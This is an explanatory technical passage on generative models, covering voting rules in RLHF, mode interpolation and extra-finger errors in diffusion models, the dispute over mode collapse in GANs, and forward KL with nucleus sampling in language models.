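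The best voting rule may depend on the decision. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cites the political theorist Miller's view that the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions may call for a majority. The choice of rule can determine the result even when everyone's ranking is known. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count selects C, instant-runoff voting selects A, and ranked pairs, which gives priority to the largest majorities, selects B.

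## How diffusion models draw sharp samples from averages, and invent mixtures

The earlier examples used diffusion models to avoid averaging, and the models produced sharp enlargements of photographs, detailed weather maps and reward distributions with several peaks. But diffusion models are usually trained with squared error, which is minimized by the conditional mean. They can still produce sharp samples because they compute a long series of conditional means, for smaller and smaller amounts of noise, rather than outputting just one. Each conditional mean moves a random starting point a little closer to a possible image.

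### An average at every noise level

Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pixel of a clean image $y$, which gives $x=y+s\varepsilon$. A network, the denoiser, then estimates $y$ from $x$ and $s$. Under squared error its best output is $D(x,s)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x$, weighted by their probability given $x$. Many models estimate the noise $\varepsilon$ instead, which is equivalent because $y=x-s\varepsilon$.

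When $s$ is large, almost any image could have produced $x$, so the denoiser's output approaches the mean of the whole dataset, as *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) notes. That mean is blurry, like a one-step restorer's output for a badly damaged photograph. When $s$ is small, only images very close to $x$ could have produced it, and their average is sharp.

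The average also shows where the more probable images lie. Let $p_s$ be the density of noisy images at level $s$, which is the data distribution blurred by a Gaussian. Differentiating that Gaussian brings down a factor of $(y-x)/s^2$, and dividing by $p_s(x)$ gives

$$\nabla\log p_s(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-x}{s^2}$$

The left-hand side is the *score*, the direction in which the log density rises fastest. A network trained only to average therefore learns the score at every noise level. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* derives this identity, known as Tweedie's formula, in a more general form.

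To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at a large $s$ and lowers the noise in steps. A simple step from $s$ to a smaller $s'$ is

$$x'=D(x,s)+\frac{s'}{s}\,\bigl(x-D(x,s)\bigr)$$

A step that halves the noise level moves $x$ halfway to the current average, and the network then computes a new average from the new position. Some samplers add a little fresh noise after each step. With an exact denoiser, enough starting noise and small enough steps, the final samples follow the data distribution.

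Squared error removes any randomness from a model's own output, as the example with two branches showed, but the noise added in that example was unrelated to the outcome. In diffusion training, each noisy image still contains some trace of the clean one, so different noisy inputs have different averages. The variety in the samples comes from the starting noise.

### Two data points

Ambrogioni (2023), in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models*, and Zhengdao Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, both work through a dataset small enough to solve exactly. The data are −1 and 1, with equal probability. Given a noisy value $x$, the odds of 1 against −1 are $e^{2x/s^2}$, so the best denoiser is

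$$D(x,s)=\tanh(x/s^2)$$

| Noise level $s$ | Best output at $x=0.5$ | Slope at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 4 |
| 0.3 | nearly 1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

At high noise, an input of 0.5 is weak evidence for 1, so the average stays near the middle. At low noise, the same input is very unlikely to have come from −1, so the average is close to 1. Suppose a sample is at 0.5 when $s=2$, and the sampler lowers the noise to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0. The averages before each step are 0.12, 0.30, 0.84 and 1.00, and the sample moves to 0.31, stays there for a step, then moves to 0.57 and 1. The first three averages are values the data never takes, but the sample still ends at a real data point.

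The change happens around $s=1$. Above that noise level, 0 is the only point that equals its own average. Below it, two more such points appear and move towards −1 and 1 as the noise falls. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how each sample becomes trapped near one of them, which determines the outcome. Ambrogioni shows that the equations match those of a simple magnet, which points one way or the other once it is cold enough.

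### How a smooth network fills the gap

The best denoiser has slope $1/s^2$ at zero. At $s=0.1$, its output rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as the input goes from −0.01 to 0.01. Neural networks tend to learn less steep functions than this. Training does little to correct them, because at this noise level an input near 0 is ten standard deviations from both data points and almost never occurs.

Zhengdao Chen fitted small networks to the two-point example with a penalty on large weights. They learned something close to a straight ramp between the two points, equivalent to a denoiser with

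$$D(x,s)=\frac{x}{1-\kappa s}\quad\text{for } |x|<1-\kappa s$$

and −1 or 1 outside that range. A smaller $\kappa$ means more smoothing. With $\kappa=2$, the slope at zero is 2.5 for $s=0.3$, where the exact slope is 11, and it falls towards 1 as the noise vanishes. A slope of 1 means that the denoiser returns its own input, so the sampler leaves the point where it is.

If the sampler uses the exact denoiser down to $s=0.3$ and this ramp from there on, about 2.3% of the final samples lie strictly between −1 and 1, and about 0.4% lie in the middle half of that gap. At $s=0.3$ the ramp raises the average squared error of the noise estimate by only about 0.02, compared with a noise variance of 1. As under forward KL, the loss penalizes filling a gap only slightly, so a model can be close to the optimum and still produce values that the data never contain.

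*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. The score is the slope of the log density. Suppose its size is at most $S$ at the edge of the data and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At a distance $d$ from the edge, the log density can then have fallen by at most $Sd+\tfrac12Ld^2$, so a model with a small $L$ must leave some density in the gap. A large $L$ allows an empty gap but does not guarantee one.

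Smoothness can also make a model lose some of its modes. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, a 2026 paper on robots that learn by imitation, proves that a generator with a limited slope cannot give more than a set share of probability to many widely separated modes. The final sampling steps must stretch small differences into large ones to separate the modes. According to the paper, regularisation that prevents this stretching leads to mode collapse.

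### Mode interpolation

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, looked for invented mixtures in trained models. Their simplest target was an equal mixture of three Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points and drew 100 million samples, enough to reveal very rare outputs. Some samples fell in the gaps between the peaks, where the target has practically no probability and the training set had no points. These samples were most common close to the peaks.

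More training data and more sampling steps each reduced the share of samples that fell in the gaps between peaks. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between the peaks at 2 and 4 than between those at 1 and 2.

They then compared the network's score with the exact score, which has a formula for this target. At low noise, the exact score jumps sharply between peaks, while the network's score was smooth. When they put the exact score into the same sampler, the samples in the gaps disappeared. This is the paper's best evidence, because the experiment changes only the score and so rules out the sampler as the sole cause.

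The two-dimensional experiment used 25 peaks in a square grid and 100,000 training points. The invented samples lay between nearest-neighbour peaks. After the grid was rotated into a diamond, invented samples still lay between the nearest peaks, but not between horizontally adjacent ones, which were further apart.

The next dataset consisted of small black-and-white images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability one half and never more than once. About 5% of the generated images contained a repeated shape, such as two squares. Averaging the pixels of two training images would give two faint squares, not two solid ones, so Aithal and colleagues propose that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional map of that representation, images with two squares lay between those with a square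 at the top and those with one at the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the test with the exact score, because such maps distort distances and an image with squares in both places would plausibly lie between the two groups however it was produced.

Finally, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It generated hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight fingers. Every hand in the photographs was clearly visible, so hidden fingers in the training data cannot be the only cause of such errors. Aithal and colleagues compare the extra fingers to the repeated squares, but they had no exact score for hands with which to test the comparison.

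### Detecting the mixtures

The steep part of the denoiser also helps identify invented samples. In the two-point example at $s=0.1$, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.01 changes the estimated clean value by 0.76, while a move of the same size near 1 barely changes it. Aithal and colleagues therefore measured the variance of the estimated clean image over a range of sampling steps and discarded samples with high variance.

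| Dataset | Invalid samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

On the synthetic datasets, the detector removed at least 95% of invalid samples and kept 96% of valid ones on average. For the shape images, filtering would reduce the invalid share from 5% to about 0.3%, but half of the discarded images would be valid. Of the labelled hand images, 40 had the wrong number of fingers and 88 had five. Filtering would reduce the invalid share from 31% to about 10%.

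Filtering matters more when a model's samples become training data. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on the grid, then trained a series of models, each only on samples from the one before. The invented points multiplied, and by the twentieth generation the 25 peaks had almost merged into one. Discarding high-variance samples between generations slowed the growth in invalid samples.

### Later tests of the smoothing explanation

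Bhosale and colleagues varied the smoothness directly. On three Gaussians, a stronger penalty on the network's weights made the learned score smoother and put more samples in the gaps between peaks. A smaller training set had the same effects. In one dimension, only about 0.005% of samples fell in the gaps, but on a grid of 25 peaks, up to 1.2% did.

They also added a term to the loss that rewards a steeper score. For a model that works directly on pixels, the share of invalid images fell from 29.5% to 3.0% on a dataset of shapes and from 22.4% to 2.3% on pictures of playing cards. On hands, it fell to about 5%, from a rate the paper gives as 11% in one table and 23% in another. The share of illegal chess positions fell only from 71% to 56%. The extra term changes training in several ways, so these results support the smoothing explanation but don't prove it for images. *Laplacian Score Sharpening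 for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from the same explanation and targets the regions between modes.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested whether using more sampling steps reduces counting errors. They trained models on simple shapes, on rendered scenes with a mug, an apple or a clock, and on hands, then counted the objects in each generated image. Raising the number of steps from 25 to 100 with a simple deterministic sampler reduced wrong counts from 3.5% to 2.3% for shapes and from 10.0% to 8.9% for scenes, but increased them from 13.0% to 14.6% for hands.

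Part of that rise comes from better image quality. With 25 steps, 18% of the hands were too distorted to count, but with 100 steps only 11% were. Among the countable hands, the share with the wrong number of fingers was nearly the same, at 15.8% with 25 steps and 16.3% with 100. A random sampler with 1,000 steps reduced that share to 11%. Coarse steps therefore add some errors, but most of the wrong finger counts remain when the steps are fine, which suggests that the network causes them.

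### Parts that do not fit together

A rival explanation is that each part of the output depends on only part of the image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks that compute each pixel from a limited neighbourhood. Without training a network, they derived the denoiser that minimises squared error under this restriction. For each pixel, it returns the average value given only the surrounding patch.

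Suppose the training set contains one black image and one white image. The optimal denoiser with no restrictions generates only those two images. A denoiser that works on patches of 3 by 3 pixels also generates a huge number of black-and-white mosaics. Every pixel in these mosaics matches the majority colour of its patch, so each patch resembles a training image even when the whole mosaic does not.

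Using four datasets of small images, Kamb and Ganguli fed the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks. Once they had matched the formula's patch sizes to the networks, it explained about 95% of the variation in the networks' outputs. Both the formula and the networks produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Late in sampling, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so the shape of one leg could not depend on how many others there were. This resembles Minka's model of two independent variables, where the optimum within a restricted family included pairs that never occur.

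The match was weaker for a network with attention layers, which link distant parts of an image. In that case, the formula explained 77% of the variation, while the exact score of the training set explained 48%. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the same patch-by-patch account, with the aim of finding a simpler general theory.

Access to the whole image is not enough to solve the problem. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, trained networks on pictures of 16 parentheses, with an even number facing each way. The networks quickly learned to draw clear parentheses, but half of their pictures broke the rule, the rate expected if each parenthesis faced a random direction. These networks included attention layers, and other designs that can use the whole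 input showed the same bias towards local information.

The exact denoiser shows why this rule is hard to learn. Code the two kinds of parenthesis as −1 and 1, so that the product of all 16 symbols must be 1. With $m_j=\tanh(x_j/s^2)$, the best estimate of symbol $i$ is

$$D_i=\frac{m_i+\prod_{j\neq i}m_j}{1+\prod_j m_j}$$

Without the rule, the best output would be $m_i$. If every $m_j$ has size 0.5, the product over the other 15 symbols is about 0.00003, so the rule has almost no effect on the best output. At very low noise, the symbols in a training picture already obey the rule, and $m_i$ is again nearly right by itself. A network that treats each symbol separately therefore loses accuracy only over a narrow range of noise levels.

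In a second test, each picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had to add up to the same total as the bottom two. Lu and colleagues trained on 470 of the 670 valid combinations. The rule held in 20.6% of the pictures from a convolutional network with attention and in about 90% of those from a transformer. But fewer than 0.5% of the pictures showed a valid combination outside the training set, so the transformer had mostly memorised its examples. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) proves for a simplified network that standard training leaves a constant error on a rule linking two parts of an image.

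The two explanations overlap. A rule that links distant parts makes the exact denoiser sensitive to small changes in several places at once, and a network that learns simple functions first will miss it. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem is missing links between parts, giving the model an explicit outline of the object should help. Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate each hand together with a mask of its shape. With 100 steps of the simple sampler, wrong finger counts fell from 14.6% to 10.5%, and hands too distorted to count fell from 10.6% to 2.3%.

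Invented mixtures also appear without Gaussian noise, so smoothing a Gaussian score cannot explain every case. *Discrete Diffusion Playground* (2026) tests models that corrupt and restore discrete symbols, using points from a rotated checkerboard as data. These models put visible probability in the empty squares, and larger models were not reliably better. A model that generated one symbol at a time, each conditioned on the ones before, put much less probability there.

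### Wrong fingers in current image generators

Commercial image models still make these errors in 2026. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) shows text-to-image outputs with extra and missing fingers, and reduces anatomical errors by fine-tuning on pairs of correct and deliberately damaged images. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) collected visible defects from generators including Midjourney and Google DeepMind's Imagen 4. The defects it kept from Midjourney were most often in hands and limbs. The images were chosen for their defects, so the collection doesn't measure how common defects are.

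Invented mixtures are probably much rarer in large models than in the small experiments. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) describes extra fingers and distorted limbs as rare and hard to find by random sampling, whereas Fu's model, trained on about 5,000 hands, drew the wrong number of fingers in more than a tenth of its images. Large models are trained on far more hands, and more data reduced invented mixtures in the experiments with Gaussians. Fu and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large public model, and found that changing the sampler affected its finger counts in much the same way as in their own model. Wrong finger counts were only weakly related to FID, a common measure of image quality, so developers can improve that score without fixing the hands.

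### Why an exact fit would only copy

A denoiser that perfectly minimised squared error on its training images would generate only those images. A finite dataset is a set of isolated points, like −1 and 1, and the exact sampler always ends at one of them. A diffusion model can therefore generate new images only if its denoiser falls short of this optimum.

Smoothing is one such failure, and it can be useful. Zhengdao Chen trained networks on points spaced evenly around a circle. The samples filled the lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon that came closer to the circle as the number of points grew. This happened without any penalty on the networks' weights. Adding noise to the training points would instead scatter samples off the circle in every direction. Chen also solved the case of data on a straight line exactly, and there the smoothed score fills gaps along the line but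 still pulls samples onto it.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, traced how this develops during training on small photographs of faces. The network first learned a smooth score that depended little on the particular training images. Its samples reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset, but it began copying training images only after roughly 300 steps per image. That is about 300,000 steps with 1,000 images, and would be about nine million with 30,000. A larger dataset therefore lets developers stop training long before the network fits the sharp, exact score.

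The same process can produce both desirable new images and impossible ones. In Kamb and Ganguli's account, combining patches can produce a new picture of a normal shirt or one of a shirt with three arms. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) similarly notes that mode interpolation can yield desirable combinations of features that never occurred together in the training data.

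The training points don't determine which gaps a model should fill. If the only data are −1 and 1, a sample at 0.3 is an error if those are the only true values, but valid if the true values cover the whole interval between them. When a program can check validity, researchers can measure how often a model produces errors and how often it produces valid new samples. On chess positions, the steeper score of Bhosale and colleagues reduced the share of illegal boards and increased the share that were legal but absent from the training set. At least some of the smoothing had therefore produced errors without helping the model generalise.

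## The dispute over mode collapse in generative adversarial networks

Diffusion models tend to fill the gaps between modes, whereas generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before them, more often lose modes. This failure, called mode collapse, is rarely total. A partly collapsed network might keep producing the same dog from different angles, or images with the same colours. Researchers at first blamed the divergence that GANs minimise. They could test this explanation unusually directly because they can train the same network to minimise many different divergences.

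### The adversarial objective

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A *generator* network turns random noise into a sample, such as an image. A second network, the *discriminator*, receives either a real sample or a generated one and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that it is real. With $p$ for the data distribution and $q$ for the generator's, the two networks compete over

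$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The discriminator maximises $V$ and the generator minimises it. For the discriminator this is the log loss on a yes-or-no question, with the sign changed. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best discriminator returns the true probability that a sample is real, $D^*(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Substituting this into $V$ gives

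$$V=2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)-2\log 2$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares $p$ and $q$ with their even mixture. It is zero only if $q=p$ and never exceeds $\log 2$. If the generator can represent the data and faces a perfect discriminator, its optimum therefore includes every mode.

Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples so confidently that $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat, and the generator learns very little. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) therefore suggested that the generator minimise $-\log D$ instead. This *non-saturating* loss became standard.

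### The first explanation and two objections

Variational autoencoders, the main alternative to GANs at the time, maximise a bound on likelihood, so researchers linked their blurred images to forward KL. They thought the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaved more like reverse KL, which would make GANs produce sharp images with little variety. The evidence was mostly a picture of one bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks, which Theis and colleagues and Huszár had both used in 2015.

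In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, the written version of a conference lecture, Goodfellow (2017) says he once believed this explanation, then argues against it. One objection is that minimising reverse KL favours covering as many modes as the model can represent. Suppose the data have ten equally common, well-separated modes. A model that copies one of them has a reverse KL of 2.30 nats, a model that copies five has 0.69, and a model that copies all ten has 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also falls, from 0.53 to 0.22 to 0. But GANs often produced fewer modes than their size allowed, so the choice of divergence could not be the whole cause.

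Goodfellow's other objection was that, in experiments, GANs trained to minimise forward KL still produced sharp images and tended to select a small number of modes. Goodfellow concluded that the training procedure caused them to select so few modes.

### Swapping the divergence

The experiments came from Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, who extended adversarial training to all f-divergences. In their version, the second network returns a number $T(x)$, and training uses

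$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f^*(T(x))]$$

where the function $f^*$ depends on the divergence. The expression is never greater than the divergence, and equals it when $T$ is optimal. For forward KL, $f^*(t)=e^{t-1}$ and the best $T$ is $1+\log(p/q)$.

They first trained a generator limited to a single Gaussian on data from a mixture of Gaussians, and compared the results with the exact optimum for each divergence.

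| Divergence | Mean: exact optimum | Mean: trained | Standard deviation: exact optimum | Standard deviation: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| Reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Adversarial training came close to the correct optimum for each divergence, and the optima differed as textbooks predict. So the choice of divergence mattered when the model family was restricted.

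Nowozin and colleagues then trained a much more flexible network on 168,103 photographs of classrooms, using each of the original GAN objective, forward KL and the squared Hellinger distance. They judged the samples equally realistic. This is good evidence that GAN samples are not sharp because GANs avoid forward KL. It is much weaker evidence about how many modes the networks cover, because the paper shows 16 samples for each objective and doesn't count modes. Goodfellow, rather than Nowozin and colleagues, claimed that these networks selected few modes.

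The results on handwritten digits suggest that the choice of divergence had some effect. The estimated log-likelihood of unseen digits was 416 nats for forward KL, 319 for reverse KL and 305 for the original GAN. A model that misses some kinds of digit should score low on this measure. But repeated runs differed by up to 50 nats, and Nowozin and colleagues did not consider the comparison conclusive.

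A later paper raised a more basic problem. Nowozin and colleagues had also adapted the non-saturating trick, letting the generator maximise the average of $T$ over its own samples, and found it useful for several divergences. Nowozin and colleagues argued that this leaves the solution unchanged, because the two updates agree when $p/q=1$. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, replied that a restricted generator may never reach that point. For forward KL, the trick reverses the direction of the divergence:

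$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[1+\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]=1-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

If the classroom network labelled "KL" used this update, it was following reverse KL, and Goodfellow's second objection loses much of its force.

### What the standard loss minimises

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, revived the divergence explanation by analysing the loss that people actually used. With the best discriminator,

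$$-\log D^*=\log\frac{q}{p}-\log(1-D^*)$$

Averaged over the generator's samples, the first term has the gradient of reverse KL and the second has the gradient of $-2\,\mathrm{JS}$, so the generator follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$. Arjovsky and Bottou argued that the reverse KL term explains why GANs produce good-looking samples and drop modes, since the Jensen–Shannon term treats the two distributions symmetrically. They were puzzled by the minus sign on the Jensen–Shannon term because it seems to push the distributions apart.

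Shannon and colleagues showed that the combination is itself a divergence, $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p)$, where $m$ is the even mixture of $p$ and $q$. They call it the softened reverse KL. Like reverse KL, it penalises implausible samples heavily and missing modes lightly. A model that copies half of the data and drops the rest has a penalty of 0.26 nats, compared with 0.69 under reverse KL. They also trained a single-Gaussian generator on two overlapping peaks. With the original loss, it reached the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the non-saturating loss, it reached a different Gaussian, the minimum of the softened reverse KL. When the generator can't match the data, the non-saturating loss therefore changes the result of training as well as its speed.

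This analysis doesn't answer the objection about capacity, because the softened reverse KL is also zero only when the model covers every mode. It also assumes that the real and generated distributions overlap, which Arjovsky and Bottou themselves doubted for images. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into thousands of pixel values can reach only a thin surface within the space of all images. Real images probably lie near another such surface, and the two surfaces hardly ever coincide over any sizeable region. A perfect discriminator can then completely separate real images from generated ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ and both directions of KL are infinite, however many modes the generator covers. To check this, Arjovsky and Bottou froze a generator after 25 passes through its training data, when its images already looked good, and trained a new discriminator against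 it. The discriminator's error quickly fell to nearly zero.

### Modes the generator never visits

Another argument concerns how the generator learns. All these losses average over the generator's own samples, and the gradient depends on how $D$ changes when a sample moves slightly. Take the earlier target with peaks at −2 and +2, and suppose the generator has copied only the right-hand peak. The best discriminator returns 1 around −2, where every sample is real, and 1/3 around +2. But $D$ is almost flat throughout the right-hand peak and starts to rise only near the midpoint, four standard deviations from the generator's centre. Only about one generated sample in 30,000 falls beyond that point, so the generator gets almost no information about the missing peak even though the discriminator detects it.

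Forward KL doesn't solve this problem in adversarial training. Its exact gradient in this example pulls the generator strongly towards the missing peak. However, when the gradient is written as an average over generated samples, about 98% of it comes from samples below −1, which the generator produces about once in a billion draws. In practice, no training batch would contain such a sample. Ordinary maximum likelihood averages over the data instead, so half of its examples come from the missing peak. Goodfellow notes more generally that a very small number of samples dominates the gradient in GANs trained for maximum likelihood. This may be why changing the divergence made less difference than the textbook account suggests.

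The generator's loss can still make the signal weaker or stronger. Lui, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks*, compared the gradients and found that the original loss gives more weight than the non-saturating one to regions that are common in the data but rare in the generator's output. In the earlier example, two outcomes are equally likely, but the model gives one of them a probability of 1 in 10,000. The gradient on that outcome's score is about −0.0008 under the original loss and −0.0001 under the non-saturating one, compared with −0.5 under maximum likelihood. Lui and colleagues call their analysis non-conclusive because the effect also depends on how the network's parameters change its output.

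### Counting modes

Metz, Poole and colleagues tested the training procedure in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). Their simplest dataset was a ring of eight Gaussians. A standard GAN put nearly all its samples on one peak, then moved to another, and kept going round the ring without ever spreading out. This is hard to explain as the minimum of a fixed divergence, because a network that had reached such a minimum would stay there.

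The cycling happens because the two networks take turns. For any fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to put all its samples on the single point with the highest $D$. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the generator moves to the next one. Goodfellow describes this as solving the game in the wrong order. The solution is the data distribution if the generator minimises against a discriminator that responds optimally to it, but a single point if the discriminator is fixed first. Alternating small updates to the two networks does not clearly favour either order.

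*Unrolling* makes the generator's gradient include how the discriminator would react to a change in the samples. Before each generator update, the program simulates several further training steps of the discriminator and computes the generator's gradient through them. With ten simulated steps, the same kind of generator quickly spread over all eight peaks. It had been able to represent them all along, which supports Goodfellow's objection about capacity.

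Metz and colleagues also built a dataset with 1,000 modes by stacking three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of an image. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator, identified the digits with a separate classifier and counted the combinations that appeared at least once.

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
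|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten steps of unrolling increased the number of modes covered about tenfold with the smaller discriminator. Switching to the larger discriminator without unrolling increased it more, from 31 to 628. Metz and colleagues chose unusually small networks for this test because networks of a more normal size covered all 1,000 modes with standard training. Neither unrolling nor a larger discriminator changes the generator's target distribution, so much of the collapse here came from a discriminator that was too weak or reacted too slowly.

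The counts are a poor measure of how evenly a generator covers the modes. For the network that produced 31 combinations, Metz and colleagues also report a reverse KL of 5.99. If that is in nats, the network's output was about as varied as two or three equally common combinations. The counts also vary greatly between set-ups. *VEEGAN* (2017), which used the same generator architecture for every method, reports 99 modes for a standard network on stacked digits and only 48.7 for an unrolled one.

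Other changes to training gave similar results on simple data. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) adds a regularisation term based on gradients, and its generator spread over the ring of eight Gaussians without first settling on a few of them. In *PacGAN* (2017), Lin, Khetan and colleagues showed the discriminator several samples at a time, all real or all generated, because a lack of variety is easier to detect in a group. With two samples at a time, the generator covered all 25 peaks of a square grid. This method does change the divergence, which is now measured between distributions of pairs. For a model that drops half the data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0.22 to 0.38 nats.

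These differences are hard to detect by looking at samples. When Metz and colleagues trained networks on small photographs, the samples looked equally good with and without unrolling. They then took a set of training images and searched for the noise input that came closest to reproducing each one. Among networks with 0, 1, 5 and 10 steps of unrolling, the ten-step network gave the best match for 61% of the images, and the network without unrolling for under 1%. A similar difference could easily have gone unnoticed in the 16 classroom pictures from each f-GAN network.

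### What the dispute left open

The choice of divergence does not fully explain mode collapse. Standard GANs lost modes that they could represent and that their divergence favoured, and better training recovered many of them. Shannon and colleagues still consider the softened reverse KL a good explanation of the mode-seeking often seen in GANs. But when they examined StyleGAN, a high-quality face generator trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty, the discriminator's outputs showed no substantial sign of mode-seeking. This evidence is only suggestive, because a learned discriminator can miss some errors.

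None of the mode-counting experiments above isolated the effect of the loss. Shannon and colleagues describe how to do so. The best discriminator gives the ratio $p/q$, so researchers can keep the discriminator's loss fixed and change only the divergence that the generator minimises. Even if the mode counts then differed, the cause could be the optimum of each divergence or the strength and noise of its gradients. A similar dispute later arose over language models that lose diversity during fine-tuning.

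Researchers also don't agree on why GAN images are sharp. Goodfellow suggested that the type of model might matter more than the divergence. A GAN's generator, for example, doesn't need the Gaussian assumption that leads a variational autoencoder's decoder to average.

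## Coverage and false combinations in language models trained by maximum likelihood

Unlike a GAN's generator, which produces samples without giving their probabilities, a language model computes the probability of any text, so developers can train it directly by maximum likelihood. Maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, which suggests that the model should have the opposite fault from mode collapse and cover everything people write but also produce text that nobody would. Language models do produce such text, but forward KL is only one of several reasons.

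### From single tokens to whole texts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log loss is a sum. Forward KL over whole texts splits up in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

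where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Training a model to predict each next token of real text therefore minimises forward KL over whole texts.

Suppose a token comes next once in 1,000 times in some context, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. This adds about 0.006 nats to the expected loss at that position, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. Scattering 1% of the probability over tokens that never come next adds only 0.010 nats. If a model can't distinguish rare tokens that are possible from those that aren't, the safest way to keep this loss low is to give nearly all of them a little probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) accordingly treats a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. It suggests that the nearly uniform part may come from stopping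 training early, often after a single pass through the data, so that every update uses text new to the model.

Small errors build up over a long sample. If a model puts 1% of its probability on impossible tokens at each step, a 200-token sample avoids all of them with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The forward KL for the whole sample is only 2.0 nats.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, but one error can lead to others. The formula averages over real prefixes, so the loss gives no weight to what the model does after a prefix that never occurs. Huszár notes that models have difficulty recovering once they have generated an unlikely prefix. Hewitt and colleagues show an extreme case with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution. Once the sampler drew a word that had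 never followed the previous four, the next context was also missing from the counts, and the text turned into nonsense.

### Cutting off the tail

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found a similar drift in OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. Text sampled directly from the model was often incoherent, and the model gave it a lower probability than it gave human text. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often.

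One remedy is to lower the *temperature* $t$, which makes each token's probability proportional to $q^{1/t}$. If one token has probability 0.2 and another 0.0001, the first is 2,000 times as likely at $t=1$ and about 52,000 times as likely at $t=0.7$. Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail without removing it and makes the text less varied. Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling*, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95, and samples only from those. The size of the set varied with the context, usually between one and a thousand tokens.

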